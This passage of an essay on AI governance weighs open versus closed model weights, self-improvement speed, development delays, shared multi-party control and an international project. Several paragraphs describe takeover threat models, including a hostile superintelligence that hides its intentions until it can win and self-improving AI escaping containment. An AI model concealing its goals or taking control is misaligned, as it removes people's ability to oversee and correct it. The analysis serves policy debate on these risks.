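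Alexander worries less about criminals using AI than about AI that turns on its makers. He expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first disaster would be small and would push governments to act. He does not expect such a warning from a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He acknowledges that biological attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so AI could go from mildly to extremely dangerous before anyone attempts one. His plan has another weakness, because a ban after the first disaster would not remove the models already published. Waiting is safe only if none of those models is dangerous enough to cause the next disaster.

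Even a stable balance among AI systems might not protect people. Bostrom points out that rivalry among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet. He also compares people in a world of competing AIs to the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to hope that siding with a strong power would keep them safe.

### Whether the frontier companies are the immediate danger

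*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November 2026 by the pseudonymous writer danielms (2026), disputes the assumption in the discussion so far that open models come close enough to superintelligence to matter. In danielms's view, the greatest present danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. Current open models are not capable enough to start this process and cannot work independently for long enough. People outside the frontier companies who download them lack the computing power for the research and training it requires. The frontier companies have that computing power, as well as stronger unreleased models. danielms thinks these companies will not regulate themselves and that governments should stop frontier development, which would not require a ban on open weights.

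The conclusion suits the writer's employer, which serves open models, as the writer discloses. The argument about computing power is still sound for most people who download a model. A criminal with a copy of Kimi K3, for example, cannot train its successor. But Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish their weights, have enough computing power to train models a few months behind the best closed ones, and either could attempt self-improvement if its models became good enough. The danger would come from what those companies did internally, whether or not they published the results. The immediate danger is therefore better attributed to whoever has the computing power and the strongest models, who at present are mostly closed companies.

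The argument also holds only for a limited time. If open models stay a few months behind, they will eventually match the closed models that began self-improvement, and scarce computing power would be the remaining barrier. If self-improvement at the frontier is fast, however, the gap will widen and open models will hardly affect who reaches superintelligence first.

The likely speed of a take-off in AI capabilities is disputed. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that self-improving AI will cause a sudden one. If he is right, there will be more time to correct mistakes, and misuse of widely available models will make up more of the total danger. If he is wrong, one or two companies may make the most important decisions within a few months.

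In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026) proposed a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He argued that this would slow the race, presumably because companies would invest less if anyone could sell their best product. Bostrom had already observed that a general rule requiring openness might slow research by removing profits, even if one developer's voluntary openness sped it up. But *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) questions whether free models would eliminate the investment needed to reach the frontier, since customers will keep paying for frontier capabilities as long as they are valuable. Gold's law would also exempt internal models, so a company could keep its strongest system to itself and use it for research, which is the situation that worries danielms most.

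### Delay, shared control and an international project

Keeping a model closed for a while and then publishing it, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, is a compromise between one holder and many. The delay protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. If that is six months away, holding a model back for two years gives perhaps six months of protection. Delaying publication doesn't protect people from a system that could take control by itself, because that danger begins when the developer first runs it.

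Amodei's proposal of 30 November 2026 addresses that earlier stage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his suggestion that a company should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Even if training took no time, this would allow only four to six generations a year, less than half the pace of one every four weeks that OpenAI's framework treats as a warning sign.

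A 90-day wait would also use up nearly all of the closed models' lead over the best open one. A company that waited alone could lose its lead to a Chinese developer, and would probably lose it sooner to a closed American one. The rule therefore needs to bind everyone close to the frontier. Sacks again objected that this was regulatory capture, and said that Amodei's plan would not work for small custom models. A threshold based on computing power would largely meet the objection about small models. Thompson (2026) observes in *Frontier Overhangs* that a slower pace would help the leading companies strategically even if their concern is sincere. Anthropic has already delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks.

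Under shared control, several institutions each have a say over a single system, and nobody has a copy to use alone. Suppose that any major use needs approval from two of three bodies, and that an ambitious leader has a 10 percent chance of capturing each body. If the captures are independent, the chance of capturing at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single body. Requiring more people to agree therefore reduces the chance of a seizure without creating more copies that holders could use alone, which would increase the chance of an accident. However, the voting requirement can also block a good use or delay an urgent defence, and it offers little protection if one government controls all three bodies.

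An international project would apply this idea to countries. Its members would have less reason to race one another, and Bostrom noted that developers who expect to share in a competitor's success have less motive to put speed before safety. Companies could get part of that benefit without merging by owning shares in each other. But an international project would concentrate the most powerful technology in one place, making it an attractive target for the kind of seizure Davidson and colleagues describe. It would also need the United States and China to join and to trust each other's reports. The size of frontier data centres makes training harder to hide, but this check weakens if developers learn to train equally good systems with much less computing power.

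The proposals of late November stop well short of this. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed it. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with companies proving their safeguards before each new threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as VandeHei and Allen report. If so, a cap on capability would matter more than how many parties hold the system, because none of them would really control it.

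### Facts and values

Much of the disagreement is about facts nobody knows yet. These include how quickly AI can improve itself, how much computing power this takes, whether separately built systems will fail in the same way, and whether defence can keep up with attack. Evidence could change minds on all of these, although some of it might come only from a disaster.

People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about how bad each outcome would be. One might regard a permanent dictatorship as nearly as bad as extinction and accept a higher risk of accidents to avoid it. Another might think almost any surviving society is better than none. The invented totals above don't reflect this disagreement, because they count a seizure of power and a catastrophe as equally bad.

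Bostrom shows that the answer also depends on whose interests count. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has reason to want the benefits of superintelligence soon, even at some risk, because almost 1 percent of them die each year. They may also favour a closer race, because a modest share of an enormous fortune is worth far more to an individual than a small chance of most of it. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will usually accept a long delay for even a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

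Some people value freedom apart from any of these outcomes. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares people who own their AI to "free yeomen" and people who depend on a company's terms to "corporate serfs". Someone who shares this view might choose open models even if a closed system served them equally well and more safely. Other people would bear part of the extra risk without having chosen it, much as the public does when a closed company decides for itself how much danger is acceptable.
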